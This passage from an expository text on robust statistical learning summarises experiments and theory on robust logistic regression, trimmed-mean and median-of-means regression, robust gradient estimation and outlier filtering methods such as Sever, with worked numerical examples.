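### Tests on classification

Mathieu and Minsker first tested logistic regression on 600 clean points in the plane. The two classes had normal distributions centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with variance 1.4 in each direction. Another 30 points near (24, 8) had the label of the class centred at (−1, −1), so they lay far on the wrong side of the best boundary. Mathieu and Minsker published their comparison with standard logistic regression as plots of the decision regions.

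A second experiment gives a more informative comparison, using the "two moons" data, in which the classes form two interlocking half-circles. Mathieu and Minsker took samples of 100 and 1,000 points, both clean and with 10% outliers at (0, 5), and averaged the accuracy over 300 runs. They compared their method with the algorithm of Lecué and colleagues, which at each step uses only the gradient of the block with the median loss.

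On clean data, the reshuffled method was nearly as accurate as standard logistic regression, even with many blocks, while the competitor became noticeably less accurate as the number of blocks k grew. The gradient formula suggests that this is because the competitor uses fewer points per step. With 1,000 points and 100 blocks, it uses ten, whereas the reshuffled method with Δ near σ uses about two thirds of the blocks, or nearly 700 points.

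With outliers, both robust methods beat standard logistic regression and performed similarly, though the reshuffled method did slightly better at large k. The competitor was consistently faster. The tests were small and two-dimensional, with all the outliers at a single point.

### Trimmed means against least squares and median-of-means

Oliveira and Resende ran a larger set of simulations, with 20 covariates and 240 trials per setting. Their min-max trimmed mean has no efficient exact algorithm, so they tried two heuristics. Both keep a current predictor and a current rival, rank the data points by the difference between their losses, and drop the points at each end of the ranking. One heuristic takes a gradient step for the predictor on the remaining points, ranks the points again, and then takes a step for the rival. The other refits the predictor and the rival by least squares on the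 remaining points.

The table gives the mean error in some of the settings, after 1,000 rounds of gradient steps or two rounds of refitting.

| Points | Outliers | Noise | Gradient steps | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5% | Normal | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 360 | 5% | Normal | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 120 | 5% | Student's t, 1 degree of freedom | 2.57 | 1.15 |
| 360 | 5% | Student's t, 1 degree of freedom | 1.95 | 0.70 |
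| 120 | 20% | Normal | 1.49 | 2.44 |
| 360 | 20% | Normal | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Refitting had the smaller mean error in 13 of the 16 settings that Oliveira and Resende report. Its error was larger only with 120 points and 20% outliers, and the gap was widest when the noise was normal.

The first two rows show the gap between theory and computation. Both heuristics have the same objective. Tripling the sample nearly halved the error of refitting but did not reduce that of the gradient steps, and further iterations did not help significantly. Much of the remaining error therefore seems to come from the search rather than a shortage of data.

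Oliveira and Resende nevertheless used the gradient version in their main comparison, because it is closer to the min-max median-of-means algorithm of Lecué and Lerasle. They tested the methods in two setups, with contamination between 0 and 40%. The trimmed mean always dropped ⌊εN⌋ + 5 points at each end, which required knowing the true ε. The median-of-means had a larger advantage because, for each sample, they used the number of blocks that minimised the method's true error, which cannot be known in practice.

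The first setup favours robust methods. The covariates are normal, the noise is normal or heavy-tailed, and every outlier has the same covariates and a response of 10,000. Least squares did poorly whenever there were outliers or heavy-tailed noise. The trimmed mean usually beat the median-of-means at intermediate contamination levels, and its advantage grew with the sample size. The median-of-means did better at very low and very high contamination, possibly because its blocks were chosen ideally.

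The second setup, the earlier example in which only a fraction p of the points have nonzero covariates and the adversary erases some of these, favours least squares. Least squares loses little because the erased points carry no information about the coefficients. The trimmed mean, however, can discard all the informative points that remain. With 1,000 points, p = 0.2 and ε = 0.064, about 200 points are informative, and the adversary erases 64 of them, leaving 136. Erased points have a loss difference of exactly zero for every pair of predictors, so the remaining informative points lie at the two ends of the ranking. The trimmed mean drops 69 points at each end, which can include all 136.

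In the larger samples, least squares was the best of the three methods at most contamination levels. Oliveira and Resende acknowledge that the setup is a caricature of missing data, but it shows that robust regression can do worse than least squares when useful data are rare.

### Making the gradient robust instead

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, avoid the non-convex objective by running gradient descent on the expected loss L, which they assume to be convex. The gradient ∇L(v) is unknown, but it is the mean of the vectors ∇ℓ_v(X), so a robust mean estimator can approximate it at each step.

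Small gradient errors do not accumulate if L is curved enough. Take squared loss with uncorrelated covariates of variance 1, so that the exact gradient is 2(v − v*). A step of size 1/2 with the exact gradient would land on v*. With an error of e in the gradient, it lands at distance ‖e‖/2 from v*. The error depends on the current v, because the gradients are more spread out when v is far from v*. Suppose that ‖e‖/2 is at most a‖v − v*‖ + b with a < 1. Repeated steps then bring the distance down towards

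b/(1 − a).

If b is of order σ_η√ε, where σ_η² is the noise variance, contamination contributes order σ_η²ε to the excess risk.

Like a loss difference, the gradient at a data point contains the noise η only to the first power, so its variance is finite if the noise has two finite moments. The guarantee also applies to the predictor that is actually computed. Prasad and colleagues contrast this with the estimators of Brownlees and colleagues and of Lugosi and Mendelson, which have good error bounds but no practical algorithm.

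Mathieu and Minsker object that estimating a whole vector at every step takes a lot of computation, and that the results are weaker for losses without strong curvature, such as the hinge loss. Prasad and colleagues assume strong curvature, and for logistic regression they have to bound the coefficients to get it.

Without that curvature, convexity still gives

L(v) − L(v*) ≤ ‖∇L(v)‖·‖v − v*‖.

If all coefficient vectors lie within distance D of one another and the learner can estimate the gradient only to within σ_g√ε, the excess risk can be of order Dσ_g√ε. Here σ_g is the largest standard deviation of the gradient in any direction. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) likewise derives excess-risk bounds from robust gradient estimation, and notes that these bounds may not be optimal.

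### Filtering out harmful points

If each coordinate of the gradient is estimated separately, the total error can grow with the dimension. With 25 coordinates and an error of 0.1σ_g in each, the error in Euclidean norm is 0.5σ_g. Filtering avoids this growth by looking for directions in which the data vary too much.

The filter works because outliers that shift the mean far must also increase the variance. If a fraction ε of the points shifts the mean by t in some direction, those points must lie at an average distance of about t/ε. They add at least about ε(t/ε)² = t²/ε to the variance in that direction. A shift of 3σ_g√ε therefore adds 9σ_g², while the clean variance is at most σ_g². The filter finds the direction of greatest variance, removes points that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has excessive variance. Finding the direction takes several passes over the data,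 each of order Nd operations, so one robust gradient takes many times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Sever, a method by Diakonikolas and colleagues, wraps a filter around an existing learning algorithm. It trains on the current data, removes points with suspicious gradients and trains again. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* gives its contamination error as order Dσ_g√ε, which is the best possible for general convex losses. But its guarantee needs a sample of order

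dΛ²/(εσ_g²) + dΛ⁴/σ_g⁴,

up to logarithms, where Λ bounds how fast any single loss can change relative to the expected loss. With d = 25, ε = 0.01 and Λ = 10σ_g, that is about 500,000 points. If the gradients are unbounded, as with normally distributed covariates and squared loss, Λ is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

The large sample ensures that one set of good points works for every coefficient vector. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* weakens this requirement by allowing a different good set for each vector. Its main algorithm also covers the space of coefficient vectors with a fine grid chosen in advance. At each step, it runs the filter at the grid point nearest the current vector and uses the result as the gradient, so the guarantee has to hold only at the finitely many grid points. The expected loss must be smooth so that its gradient changes little between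 neighbouring grid points, but the individual losses need not be smooth.

This reduces the required sample to order d/ε, or 2,500 points in the example, again up to logarithms. In the notation used here, the excess risk is of order

Dσ_g(√ε + √(ds/N)).

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the same work extends it to unknown σ_g and to nonsmooth expected losses. With 10,000 points and a confidence parameter of s = 9.2, the bound is about 0.25Dσ_g, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second term contributes about 0.15Dσ_g of this because s multiplies the dimension d. If s were added to d instead, that term would be about 0.06Dσ_g.

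*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) applies related ideas to learning that must also be robust to a change in the distribution after training. For linear predictors and losses with bounded slope, such as the hinge loss, contamination again adds an error of order √ε, multiplied by the length of the best coefficient vector. The covariates need only have bounded covariance.

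*Sharp High-Probability Statistical Rates for Heavy-Tailed Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for clean data with heavy tails. Its rates apply to methods that use a fresh noisy gradient at each step, even if the loss has corners. Let σ_g again be the noise in the worst direction, and let σ_total be the root-mean-square length of the whole noise vector. With two finite moments, earlier bounds multiplied the confidence term √s by √(σ_g·σ_total), and the new bound multiplies it by σ_g alone. If the noise is equally strong in 25 directions, σ_total is 5σ_g, so the term shrinks by a factor of about 2.2. With strong curvature, the bound contains the square of this term, which shrinks by a factor of five.
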